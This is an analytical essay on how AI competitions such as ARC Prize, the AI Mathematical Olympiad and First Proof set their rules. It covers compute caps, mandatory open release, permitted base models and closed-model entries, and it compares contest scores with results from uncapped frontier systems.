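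A narrower experiment by Nguyen and Trinh comes closer to isolating the cap's effect because it keeps the base model the same. When ARC Prize tested Qwen3.8-27B with no 12-hour limit, the model scored 42.36% at $0.45 a puzzle. Under the contest's limits, Nguyen and Trinh started at 26.81% and reached 44.03%. They limited the length of the model's reasoning and gave every grid a long first attempt before starting any second one. They also had the model write a program after each answer and checked that program against the puzzle's examples. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct reasoning contributed too, but most of the gain came from the other changes.

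So careful engineering made up for a loss of about 15 points. The cap may still have lowered scores, because the model that ARC Prize tested had none of these improvements and might have scored well above 44% with them and more time.

### The gap on unfamiliar games

The gap is larger on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that a capped entry called Sarbloh scored 16.53 on the contest's hidden games. The two results come from different runs on different selections of games, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

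Even some open-weight models run poorly on the contest machine. ARC Prize offers entrants a template built on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, but its *GPT OSS on Kaggle* warns that the model runs slowly there and advises entrants to use it only for selected decisions.

Scores on the public games are a poor guide to these results, partly because developers can study those games for as long as they like. Sarbloh cleared 143 of 183 public levels, or 78%, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the contest's 16.53, which also counts how efficiently a program plays. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a system called Tycho has a score of 100% at a cost of $2,986. Its makers tested it on the public games and submitted the result themselves, so the score is not evidence that Tycho would beat Astra on hidden games.

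Astra's score depends heavily on the harness. With the Standard harness, which keeps notes, Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort, at a cost of $26,098. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and condenses long conversations. At the same effort setting, it raised the score to 98.6% and cut the cost to $17,332. Astra's best score with this harness was 99.9%, at a slightly lower effort setting.

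ARC Prize publishes both results. The Standard harness allows a more even comparison between companies because it does not depend on a provider's own method of storing reasoning. But if Astra can finish nearly every game when it keeps its earlier reasoning, its lower score partly reflects the harness discarding that reasoning. The contest does not have to choose between harnesses, because each team supplies its own and ARC Prize scores the whole system.

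The Standard results also show that a spending cap does not always limit how hard a model thinks. Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and cost $48,090, almost twice its cost at maximum effort. According to ARC Prize, a model that thinks harder solves the games in fewer moves and so makes fewer calls. A $30,000 spending limit would have excluded the medium-effort result and admitted the maximum-effort one, which scored higher.

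### What kind of work a cap rewards

Besides saving money, compute caps help researchers compare programs. If two programs run on the same machine with the same model, any difference in their scores must come from something other than the hardware or the model. Sarbloh's makers compared it in this way with the harness from Tufa Labs, which had won the June award. After two hours, Sarbloh had cleared 97 public levels to Tufa's 63, but after 8.2 hours its lead was only 143 to 129. More time let the slower program narrow the gap, so a generous cap might have hidden much of the difference.

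*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* reports a similar effect in a comparison of a simple explorer with a program that keeps learning how a game works as it plays. Given 1,000 moves per game, the explorer cleared the first level in 32% of runs and the learning program in 46%. When runs were cut off at 380 moves, those rates fell to 13% and 40%. The tighter limit thus favoured learning from fewer moves, which is close to what ARC Prize wants to encourage. These results came from public games held back from the learning program's training, however. The program scored 0.20 on the contest's leaderboard, so learning quickly was not enough to do well there.

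The best-known low-compute method from ARC Prize is the Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau. It has 7 million parameters, while NVARC's main model has more than 500 times as many. The model starts with a draft answer and numerical working notes. It revises the notes several times, uses them to improve the answer, and repeats this up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

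That would not have won a contest on score, but it won the 2025 paper award, which paid $50,000, twice the prize for the top score. Accuracy was one of six equally weighted criteria for that award. The others included novelty and how well the paper explained why the method worked. NVARC, a team with more resources, then built an improved version of the model into its winning solution, so the idea did contribute to the top score.

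In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer GPU. He says he wants to keep costs low enough for anyone in the world to work on the problem. The model scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. A small model may still need a lot of evaluation compute. CompressARC, which won third prize for papers in 2025, has only 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, but it needs about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer GPU. At that rate, 240 puzzles would take 80 hours.

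Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, went further and used no neural network. Their program, AlexNot, searches for short rules that explain a puzzle's examples. It costs $0.000035 a puzzle and scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 set. They compare this result with the top three scores of 2025, but that comparison favours AlexNot because those scores came from private puzzles. Running AlexNot alongside NVARC's published model under contest conditions is a better test. AlexNot gets through all 240 hidden puzzles in less than five minutes, leaving almost the full 12 hours for the NVARC model, and together they scored 31.53%. Nguyen and Trinh's average for the NVARC model alone was 28.96%. The improvement of about 2.6 points is promising but not much larger than the normal variation between runs.

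None of this proves that the cap produced these methods, because people with one GPU look for methods that need little compute whether or not there is a prize. But a cap can make such methods useful in a contest. Without one, an entrant with access to Gemini 3 Pro would have had little reason to add a program that solves 13% of the public puzzles.

The organisers make a broader argument for limiting compute. *ARC Prize 2025* says that closing the remaining accuracy gap on these puzzles depends mainly on engineering, while improving efficiency still depends on "fundamental science and new ideas". If that is right, a contest without a cap would mostly reward engineering, and a cap would push entrants towards the scientific problem.

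Nguyen and Trinh's entry is an awkward case for this argument, because the cap led them to do a lot of engineering too. Their best model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 125 billion parameters, divided into many small networks called experts, of which only a few work on any one token. The experts took up so much memory that the machine could not work on many puzzles at once, so they removed the less useful ones, cutting the number in each layer from 512 to 296. This, together with a more compact way of storing the model's working data, made room for 1.96 million tokens instead of 0.55 million. The work is skilled and may help others run large models on cheap hardware, but it is less clearly a new idea about how machines could reason.

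The main argument against the cap is that the winning system is no longer close to the best. Anyone who followed only the contest in 2025 would have concluded that AI could solve about a quarter of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, when a system outside it had already solved more than half. How much this matters depends on whether the sponsor wants to measure what AI can do or to encourage cheap methods that others can copy. An uncapped leaderboard also does not shut out individuals entirely. Land appears on it under his own name, with a higher score than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, but his system costs thousands of dollars to evaluate.

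ARC Prize has responded by keeping the contest capped and reporting other systems separately. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and labels contest entries as a separate group, so readers can see both cheap and expensive entries without treating either as the overall winner.

The prize money also depends less on the score than it did. For the 2026 puzzle contest, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets aside $275,000 for the eight highest-scoring entries and another $275,000 for the best written account of a solution, which judges mark on six criteria. The first team to reach 85% within the hardware limits would receive a $150,000 bonus, down from $700,000 for the same score in 2025.

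## What does compulsory open release achieve, and whom does it keep out?

The publication rule that let Nguyen and Trinh start from NVARC's model sets different terms for an entrant's own work and for borrowed work. Under the 2026 rules on ARC Prize's competition page, entrants who want a prize must release all the code and methods they wrote under a "permissive public domain license" such as CC0 or MIT-0. These licences let anyone copy, change or sell the work without paying or crediting its author. Borrowed code and methods need only a licence that allows public sharing. The rules' examples are Apache-2.0 and GPLv3, which both attach conditions, such as keeping the author's copyright notice. An entrant can therefore use someone else's library without persuading its author to drop those conditions.

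An entry cannot reach closed models such as OpenAI's GPT from the sealed scoring machine. Even if a company let an entrant upload a copy of its model, the entry would break the licence rule unless the company also let the public share the model. ARC Prize (2025) notes that Poetiq released its harness for Gemini 3 Pro as open source, but running that system still requires buying access to Google's model.

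The licence rule does not mention trained parameters, but ARC Prize asks for entries that others can reproduce, which will often mean releasing the parameters too.

### The best score of 2024

MindsAI, a team whose members included Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, finished the 2023 contest with 33% on the private puzzles and reached 55.5% in 2024. The team had pioneered test-time training on these puzzles. Before answering a new puzzle, a program that uses this method briefly trains its model on altered copies of that puzzle's few worked examples, so each puzzle gets a slightly different model. Chollet and colleagues report that no program whose model predicts the answer grid directly had scored above 11% without such training.

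MindsAI chose not to publish its code, so it received nothing. ARC Prize (2024) gave first place and $25,000 to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Nobody reached the 85% required for the $600,000 grand prize, so MindsAI gave up only $25,000 in top-score money. The organisers' reports do not explain the team's decision, but a company that hoped to raise money or sell a product based on its method could easily value keeping the method secret at more than that.

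The public lost less than one would expect from the ranking. MindsAI solved two more puzzles out of 100 than the published winner, and its main idea had already spread. According to Chollet and colleagues, MindsAI's results inspired many teams to invent their own versions of test-time training. The ARChitects and Ekin Akyürek's team both did so and published their code. Akyürek's team scored 47.5% on ARC Prize's second leaderboard, which had looser limits. Knowing that the approach worked was enough for rivals to develop theirs, but they had to repeat engineering that MindsAI had already done. Nobody outside MindsAI could check what else its program contained.

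### Publishing before the final score

In 2024, a team could see its score on the private puzzles before deciding whether to publish its solution. The rules for *ARC Prize 2025* require teams to release their solutions before they receive their official private scores.

Requiring teams to publish before they learn the results can make more methods public. Suppose a team's method is worth $15,000 to it as a secret, and publishing destroys that value. The team is equally likely to finish first, for $25,000, or second, for $10,000. If it can decide after learning the result, it publishes when it comes first and keeps the secret when it comes second, so the public gets the method half the time. If it must decide before learning the result, it always publishes, because the expected prize of $17,500 exceeds the value of the secret.

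But if the secret is worth $20,000, the new order has the opposite effect. A team that saw its result first would still publish after a win, but one that has to commit beforehand would turn down the expected $17,500 and not publish. The 2025 rule should therefore produce more releases from teams with moderately valuable secrets, including teams that end up losing, and fewer from teams with more valuable ones. In practice, teams can roughly tell from the live leaderboard where they will finish, which weakens both effects.

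Under the new order, a team that refuses to publish also gets no official private score, which a start-up may want more than the cash. MindsAI received no prize in the 2024 contest, but the organisers printed its private-set score in their technical report, and it could show that score to investors or customers. In the stricter 2026 terms for the ARC-AGI-2 contest, ARC Prize warns that it will remove prize-eligible participants who do not release their solutions.

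MindsAI did publish in 2025, when it competed as part of Tufa Labs and won the $5,000 third prize. Its code, a paper and a write-up are all public. It is unclear whether the new rule prompted this, because the team had also changed organisation and its main technique was no longer much of a secret once the ARChitects and Akyürek's team had released theirs.

Giotto.ai's absence from the 2025 results is harder to interpret. A snapshot of the standings on a page for *ARC Prize 2025* shows the team in first place with 27.08%, about ten points ahead of the ARChitects. Yet it is not among the five winners, the last of whom scored 6.53%, and ARC Prize's announcement of the results does not mention it. The team may have declined to publish, withdrawn for another reason or done much worse on the private puzzles. If it declined to publish, the 2025 rule kept out a stronger entry than the one MindsAI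 withheld in 2024.

### What later teams reused

In the clearest case of reuse, NVIDIA's team, NVARC, built on the ARChitects' work. ARC Prize describes NVARC's winning 2025 entry as a combination of an improved ARChitects-style model, which trains on each puzzle at test time, and parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model. Both earlier works were already public. NVARC added its large supply of synthetic puzzles and finished ahead of the ARChitects.

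The ARChitects, who were outsiders, thus helped a corporate team to beat them by releasing their work, and they received $10,000 while the winner, NVARC, received $25,000. This was a good result for ARC Prize, because the best published score rose and NVARC's model became available to everyone in turn, but for the ARChitects it was a disadvantage of having won the year before. A team with little computing power may have good ideas that a better-equipped rival can exploit more fully, and a public-domain licence does not entitle the author to any of the proceeds.

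The ARChitects, however, say they did not release their best model of 2024, in a write-up published by Lambda (2025), the cloud company that lent them machines. The model scored 56.5%, but they submitted it too late for it to count. They say having it gave them a "kickstart" in 2025.

This broke no rule, since the requirement applied only to the winning entry. But it means the two highest scores from 2024's contestants, 56.5% and 55.5%, both came from systems that their makers kept private. The ARChitects' better model improved partly because they trained it on ARC-Heavy, a set of practice puzzles that other researchers released publicly in the last days of the 2024 contest.

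The withheld model and a faster search for answers helped the team briefly lead the 2025 leaderboard in July and reach 16.94% in August. The team then concluded that the approach would not be strong enough. Its final entry used a different base model and a new method of revising its guesses, so the withheld model does not explain the team's second place.

An organiser would struggle to prevent this kind of withholding. It can check that a winner has released the program that ran on the organiser's scoring machine, but it cannot see what else the team has trained. A team that keeps improving its system after the deadline will also know more than it has published.

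### Does it help to publish sooner?

In ARC Prize, most teams learn how their rivals' programs work only after the contest ends. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested letting contestants learn this during the contest. They used TopCoder, the programming platform that also supplied the evidence on contest size. Contestants had two weeks to write a program for a Harvard Medical School task, which was to identify the gene segments that made up each of 100,000 genetic sequences. Software scored the programs on accuracy and speed.

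The researchers put the 733 people who signed up into sets with similar skill ratings, then randomly divided each set among three groups of roughly equal size. In the first group, people could see everyone's scores but not each other's code until the end. In the second, everyone in the group could see each program as soon as it was submitted. The third group worked privately for the first week and openly for the second.

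| | Shared after the contest | Shared from week two | Shared throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Immediate sharing produced the best program with the least work. Active participants in that group reported working an average of 10.0 hours, compared with 14.1 in the group that shared nothing until the end. Thirty of the 33 opened at least one program by someone else, and those 30 opened an average of 34 each. The benefit went mainly to the top scorers, since the median score was slightly lower with immediate sharing than without it.

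Immediate sharing made the programs less varied. Three experts classified each program by which of ten basic techniques it used, and found 19 combinations with immediate sharing and 27 without. The scores of people who could see each other's work also rose together along similar paths, while the others' scores were scattered. Following a similar path led to a very good solution in this contest, but on another problem everyone might have settled early on a mediocre one.

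The fall in submissions is much larger than the fall in participation, and firmer. Boudreau and Lakhani call the fall in participation significant, but a simple test on the raw counts, 46 of 245 against 33 of 244, suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. Each rule was tested on only one group, so a single brilliant program, copied by others, could have decided the comparison of best scores. The researchers warn against expecting immediate sharing to produce better solutions elsewhere. They put more weight on the trade-off between reuse on one side and effort and variety on the other.

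The groups also had different prize rules. Without sharing, all $1,000 a week went to the five best programs, but with immediate sharing, half of it went to people whose earlier code the top programs had used. First place in the sharing group was therefore worth half as much, which may explain some of the lost effort.

ARC Prize has no equivalent of that second half. Its terms include no payment to a team whose published work ends up in someone else's winning entry, as the ARChitects' work did in NVARC's entry. Boudreau and Lakhani relied on contestants to declare what they had used. These declarations did not affect a contestant's own winnings, so nobody had a financial reason to hide what they had used. With prizes as large as ARC Prize's, friends might credit each other for work they had not used, and an organiser would have to check the declarations.

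### The milestone prizes

In 2026, ARC Prize introduced some code sharing during the contest. Two milestone prizes on the ARC-AGI-3 track reward the best open-source entries at fixed dates before the November deadline. The first, worth $37,500, covered work up to 30 June, and ARC Prize published the three winners' code while the contest was still running. It advised newcomers to copy one of the winning entries or one of its own templates.

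Tufa Labs won with a program called The Duck. It treats each game as a coding problem, so its Qwen model writes and runs short pieces of Python, then uses the results to choose a move. It discards the oldest messages so it can keep playing without running out of room for text. The Duck follows on from StochasticGoose, Tufa Labs' winning entry in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, a 30-day trial contest in 2025 that used three private games. Tufa Labs had released that code too, and Jack Cole of MindsAI advised on it.

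Reki, in second place, and Murad, in third, both started from ARC Prize's template and swapped its model for Gemma. Both programs show the model pictures of the game. Reki's lets users switch individual features on and off, so other teams can more easily find out which ones help. Murad had built tools for proposing several moves and choosing between them, but his best run had all of them turned off. A rival reading the code could learn from that without spending weeks building the same tools.

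The release was useful within the same contest. For example, the makers of Sarbloh could compare their program with Tufa Labs' on the same machine. But two of the three winning programs have almost the same design, which looks like the convergence that Boudreau and Lakhani observed. In this contest, the convergence probably began with the template, before any entrant had published.

Innovation Growth Lab, summarising the TopCoder experiment for policymakers, suggests that sharing during a project helps more when people already know an effective solution, and that sharing at the end may be better when they don't. By that reasoning, the milestones would fit better in the ARC-AGI-2 track, because ARC Prize thinks accuracy on those puzzles is now mainly a matter of engineering. But all the milestones are in the newer contest on unfamiliar games, which the organisers expect to require new ideas.

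The organisers' choice has some merit. Few people had ever written a program for such games, and a working example may bring in entrants who would not otherwise know how to begin. ARC Prize also pays extra for the early releases, and a team can presumably skip the milestone to keep its method private until November. The loss of effort and variety should therefore be smaller than when everyone's code becomes visible at once.

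The second milestone closed on 30 September. ARC Prize does not appear to have announced the winners as of early October 2026, so it is too soon to tell whether the leading programs have become more similar since June.

### Paying for an explanation

A team can comply with a release rule by publishing thousands of lines of code that nobody else understands. In 2026, ARC Prize changed the terms of its ARC-AGI-2 track in a way that makes a good explanation more valuable. The earlier terms, from ARC Prize's staging site, date from just before the contest opened in March and may have been a draft. The new terms were in place by June.

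| | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | $425,000 | $75,000 |
| Other places | $75,000 over four places | $200,000 over seven places |
| Best write-up | Nothing on this track | $275,000 |
| Bonus for reaching 85% | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | $700,000 | $700,000 |

Under the March terms, the top scorer would have received 61% of the money if they released their solution, gave an interview and met a condition on "solution type" that the page did not define. By June, the top score alone was worth 11% of the money, and the grand prize was for the best write-up. Teams must submit their write-up with all their released materials within seven days of the deadline. Judges score each write-up from 0 to 5 on six criteria and average the scores.

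If accuracy is one of the six criteria, as it was for the 2025 paper award, scoring 2 instead of 5 for accuracy lowers a write-up's average by only half a point. A clear account of a new idea could make up the difference.

The June terms also pay more teams for publishing. A team in sixth place would have earned nothing in March and can now earn $20,000. The results of the first ARC contest, in 2020, are a reason to want more than the winner's code. The best entry solved 20% of the private puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49%, according to Chollet and colleagues. The weaker entries clearly contained a lot that the best one lacked, although a program that combined them would still have had to pick out the right answers.

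The change is less attractive to a company with a valuable secret. In March, a team confident of the highest score could have expected $425,000 for releasing its secret. In June it could count on only $75,000, and anything more depended on the judges or on reaching 85%. Entrants can also be less sure of a judged prize, because a test score is easier to check than an opinion of how well someone explained a theory.

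### The companies that stay away

ARC Prize has acknowledged that its release rule discourages some of the teams it wants to attract. At the end of the 2024 contest, it knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had shifted their priorities towards its puzzles, and had heard from several large corporate laboratories with new projects of their own. It said its incentive for publishing was "not quite compatible with these types of teams", and gave MindsAI as the example.

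A release rule can keep out a small start-up while admitting a much larger company, because its effect depends on what each company sells. A start-up whose main asset is a reasoning method would be giving that asset to every competitor, including those with more computing power. NVIDIA, one of the richest companies in the world, mainly sells processors, and people who download NVARC's model may well run it on them. NVIDIA also gets publicity from a win, and its announcement of the victory calls the contest "the most open, reproducible arena" for testing this kind of reasoning.

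A frontier laboratory has more to lose from open release than either. The 2026 ARC Prize fund totals $2 million, and no plausible increase would persuade OpenAI to release GPT-6 Astra openly.

The organisers reply that they are paying for open progress. Chollet and colleagues argue that industry laboratories no longer publish most frontier AI research, and that ARC Prize rewards sharing for that reason. A company that doesn't want to share its work can still use the public puzzles and have its system tested outside the contest. In 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported ARC-AGI results when they released models. The release rule therefore denies such companies the prize money, but the public can still learn how well their models perform.

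This reply is convincing for frontier laboratories. If OpenAI could win while keeping Astra closed, ARC Prize would be paying for a result that OpenAI had already produced and that nobody else could build on. The reply is weaker for small companies with new methods. ARC Prize wants new ideas, but a start-up that has one may not be able to afford to give it away. Under the 2024 rules, a team could display its score and keep its code, and test-time training still spread because a high score was enough to send other teams looking for the method. By removing teams that refuse to publish, ARC Prize may also deprive other teams of the hints those scores would have given them.

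It is also hard to know how much of the published work exists because of the rule. Chollet and colleagues credit the 2024 contest with the release of the ARChitects' and Akyürek's systems, but they ran the contest, and academic researchers usually publish anyway. Jeremy Berman and Ryan Greenblatt released their programs for that year's second leaderboard, which offered no prize money. Even NVIDIA might not have needed the incentive, since it had already released the base model that the ARChitects used for their winning 2024 entry.

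## Which existing models may entrants build on?

Entries to ARC Prize and the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO) run offline, so both prizes depend on companies that publish their models' parameters. NVIDIA employees have won both, each time starting from a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

An organiser can narrow the choice by listing the permitted models or by setting a date by which a model must be public. The scoring machine also narrows it, because a model must fit in the machine's memory and finish running within the time limit.

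### Three progress prizes

Progress Prize 1 ran from 1 April to 27 June 2024. Its problems were at the level of intermediate high-school competitions, easier than those of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Of the $1.048 million that XTX Markets offered, up to five top teams would share $253,952. The other $794,000 or so would go to the first team to answer at least 47 of 50 problems correctly on both the public and private leaderboards. If no team did, that money would roll over to the next year.

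Nobody came close. Numina won $131,072 with 29 correct answers, according to *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), a paper by an entrant in a later round. But the contest attracted newcomers. ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* reports 1,401 participants on 1,161 teams. It was the first competition for 392 of them, including 32 in the top 100, so newcomers were about as common near the top as in the whole field.

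For Progress Prize 2, AIMO raised the difficulty to national olympiad level and commissioned 100 new problems. *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (Rute, 2024), a mathematics forum post relaying the announcement, describes them as "AI hard", meaning that brute-force calculation or guesswork would not solve them. Each entry had five hours on four L4 GPUs to answer 50 problems, an average of six minutes each. More than 2,200 teams took part, and NVIDIA's team won with 34 correct answers.

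Progress Prize 3 raised the difficulty to IMO-level problems. It kept the five-hour limit but replaced the four L4s with one H100, a much more powerful GPU with 80 GB of memory. *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), a forum post, lists about $270,000 for first place and $1,589,248 for a score of 47. The larger sum is about twice the amount left over from Progress Prize 1, which is consistent with nobody having won the larger prize yet.

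| Contest | Level of problems | First prize | Highest score out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Prize 1 (2024) | Intermediate high-school competitions | $131,072 | 29 (Numina) |
| Progress Prize 2 (2024–25) | National olympiads | $262,144 | 34 (NVIDIA) |
| Progress Prize 3 (2025–26) | IMO | About $270,000 | 46 (top of the leaderboard in April 2026, not a final result) |

Scores rose even though the problems were supposed to be getting harder. Better hardware explains some of the rise, but the models that entrants could download had also improved a great deal.

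### What NVIDIA borrowed

NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, the company's own account of its win, describes an entry that drew on three published models. The seven-person team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on millions of worked solutions, most of which came from two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Training a small model to imitate the reasoning of a larger one is called distillation.

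The hardware limit did not apply to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which were used to generate solutions before scoring. Entrants could therefore use solutions from models too large or too slow for four L4 GPUs, if they had enough computing power to run them.

The team also used the scoring machine more efficiently. Its program attempted each problem several times in parallel and chose the most common answer. To save time, it stopped the remaining attempts once enough had agreed, for example four of 12. Storing the model's numbers in a more compact form made the model 1.5 times as fast. ReDrafter, an Apple method in which a small helper predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them, sped it up by a further 1.8 times. Together, these two changes let the model do about 2.7 times as much reasoning in the same five hours.

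NVIDIA directed its $262,144 prize to its charitable foundation, so it is unlikely to have entered for the money. Igor Gitman, a member of the team, said that they would have worked on mathematical reasoning anyway, and that the contest let them test their models on somebody else's problems. The team put its improvements into NeMo-Skills, NVIDIA's public software for training and running language models. The company also used data and techniques from the project to train Llama Nemotron Ultra, a model it released at about the same time.

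Christof Henkel also regained first place in Kaggle's ranking of more than 23 million users, and Ivan Sorokin, who later won ARC Prize as one of NVARC's two members, became a Grandmaster.

In the contest model described earlier, NVIDIA has a high value of winning and a low cost of effort, because much of the effort was work it wanted done for its products. Doubling the prize would probably not have made it try harder. The publication rule was also little burden, since NVIDIA already planned to share the data and models. The same rules leave an outsider who needs the prize money to pay for computing in a very different position.

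### How much of the score comes from the base model?

Nitarach's experiments in Progress Prize 3 show that entrants could use a published model without training it themselves. They include 21 scored runs of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that ARC Prize also offers in a template, with no training by Nitarach. Its 117 billion parameters only just fit on AIMO's machine, taking up about 75 of the H100's 80 GB.

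Nitarach's program gave the model eight attempts at each problem, let it write and run Python code, and chose an answer by a weighted vote. The runs averaged 39.3 correct answers out of 50. A year earlier, NVIDIA's specialists had won with 34 on problems that AIMO described as easier. The machines and problems were different, so the five-point difference is not a precise measure of progress. Still, a model that anyone could download for free had apparently done better than one that a well-equipped team had trained on millions of solutions.

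The development compute NVIDIA used for training gave it an advantage in one contest, but a better base model could erase much of that advantage by the next. OpenAI did not enter Progress Prize 3, but by publishing gpt-oss-120b it helped set the standard that every entrant had to beat.

Nitarach then tried to improve on the model's average by changing its instructions. The idea was that voting works best when the attempts make different mistakes. If *N* attempts have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth only

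N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent attempts. With eight attempts and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 2.6. Nitarach therefore told some attempts to start with small cases, others to work backwards, and others to classify the problem first.

The new instructions did not help, and mostly made individual attempts weaker. The model already chose its words randomly enough to make varied mistakes, and the measured correlation between those mistakes was slightly below zero. An equal mix of four strategies scored 38. The best single result was 41, but Nitarach got 38 and 34 when repeating it. Replacing gpt-oss-120b with the smaller gpt-oss-20b had a much larger effect, lowering the average to 31.0.

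That last figure is based on only three runs, which scored 28, 30 and 35. Nitarach tested instructions and sampling settings, not fine-tuning, so the paper does not show that entrants cannot improve a base model. The leaderboard's top score of 46 suggests that somebody had found something better, though luck may have contributed.

Luck matters more when many teams use the same model. Nitarach's runs scored between 34 and 42, and each had roughly a 5.6% chance of reaching 42. A team that used all 42 of its submissions on the same program would have about a 91% chance of reaching that score at least once. On the same assumptions, it would have about one chance in 600 of reaching 46. If 2,000 teams did this, a few might score 46 without improving the model. A final ranking on separate problems removes some of this luck.

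The organisers' analysis, which Nitarach cites, suggests that an entrant could still contribute a better way of selecting answers. Given 20 attempts at each private problem, the unmodified gpt-oss-120b found the correct answer at least once on about 45.5 of the 50. Given 100 attempts, it did so on about 49. But voting among its attempts often selected a more common wrong answer. A program that recognised correct answers more reliably could gain several points, and an outsider might well write one. That alone would not be enough to win the large prize, however, because the contest machine had time for only about eight attempts per problem.

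### The same contest without the limits

In March 2025, AIMO and OpenAI tested o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's closed o3 reasoning model, on 50 problems from Progress Prize 2. According to AIMO's account, published that September, the model answered 43 correctly at the lowest of three compute levels, 46 at the middle level and 47 at the highest. NVIDIA's winning entry had scored 34. Nitarach's summary says that commercial models could solve all 50 with enough compute, so the two accounts may use different ways of counting answers.

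The gap of nine to 13 problems reflects the contest's limits as well as the difference between a closed model and an open one. NVIDIA's entry had five hours on four L4 GPUs, whereas o3-preview ran outside those limits. The gap would be wider on the public problems, because NVIDIA's score of 34 comes from the final problems, on which its model did better.

Even so, the contest results understated what AI could already do, as ARC Prize's did that year. By 1 December 2025, entrants using open models had scored 38 on the harder problems of Progress Prize 3.

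### A contest for fully open models

In June 2026, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest with a much stricter rule. Entrants may build only on the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families, whose makers publish their training data and code as well as their parameters. The rule excludes gpt-oss, Qwen and Gemma, which include the base models behind NVIDIA's win and all three of ARC Prize's June awards.

AIMO's earlier publication requirement could not cover the data Alibaba had used to train Qwen. When an entrant starts from a fully open model and publishes its own work, other researchers can inspect the whole process.

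AIMO also changed the test. The new contest has six IMO-style problems, the same number as the real Olympiad, and experts grade the proofs. In the progress prizes, software checks only the final answer, so a program can earn a mark with faulty reasoning or a lucky guess. Experts catch this, but they cannot read fifty proofs from each of thousands of teams. With only six problems, one lucky proof can also move an entrant far up the ranking.

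The stricter rule may help outsiders less than its openness suggests. Nitarach reached a respectable score with gpt-oss-120b without doing any training. If the permitted models are weaker, entrants will have to do more training themselves, and teams with their own GPUs will have an advantage again. The rule makes most sense for a sponsor who wants to understand how models learn mathematics and can accept lower scores.

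A contest in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers, also uses AIMO entries. In the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, participants receive a problem and one of two models from Progress Prize 3. They must decide whether the model answers robustly or relies on a spurious pattern. The organisers sort models into these two groups partly by altering problems and seeing how the models respond.

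AIMO now requires reports on how its winners trained their models, and participants can also apply for these reports. Later teams can learn much more from such a report than from a model's parameters.

### Allowing closed models

First Proof, a mathematics benchmark with no prize, has taken nearly the opposite approach. Its organisers collect ten research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published and ask AI systems to prove the results.

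For the first batch, in February 2026, anyone could try any system. Participants ran the tests themselves, and the organisers neither graded the answers nor checked how much people had helped. OpenAI used a model it was still training. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the company's models worked alongside expert mathematicians, although the rules said that all the mathematical ideas had to come from the AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought at least six of the ten proofs were probably correct, but acknowledged the method "leaves a lot to be desired". Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one of the six.

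The open rule gave the public a glimpse of an unreleased model, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the work the model had done.

In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers set five conditions for the next round:

- The entry must be a program that calls models which any member of the public could use by 28 May 2026.
- It must attempt all ten problems within 24 hours, with no further human input.
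- It must record how many tokens it reads and writes, including those it uses for reasoning.
- The organisers may publish its code, logs and answers.
- It must perform about as well as the best public models.

The organisers ran each entry themselves on a newly rented computer. They accepted OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams. About 30 mathematicians graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. The highest score was six out of ten, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026).

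These rules make it very hard for a person to help the AI secretly. They also let a university team use the same closed models as everyone else, without training one or buying GPUs. The cut-off date was the day testing began, so a team could switch to a new model until shortly before then. A sponsor who sets an earlier date gives entrants a stable model to work with, but the results will be out of date sooner.

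The rules also exclude companies' strongest unreleased systems. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* notes that Google's mathematics system, Aletheia, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos were absent. OpenAI was the only large technology company to take part. The requirement to match the best public models probably also discouraged entries based on open-weight models.

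As with Poetiq's open-source harness, other researchers still have to buy access to the closed model underneath. If the company withdraws that model, they can no longer repeat the test.

AIMO could not adopt First Proof's rule allowing closed models without other changes, because calling a closed model means sending the problem to the company that runs it. First Proof can accept this because it tests each system once and then publishes the problems. AIMO and ARC Prize score thousands of entries on the same hidden problems over several months, so a leak early in the contest would make the later scores unreliable. To allow closed models, they would need either new problems for every test or firm guarantees about what the companies do with the problems they receive.

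### How far behind are open-weight models?

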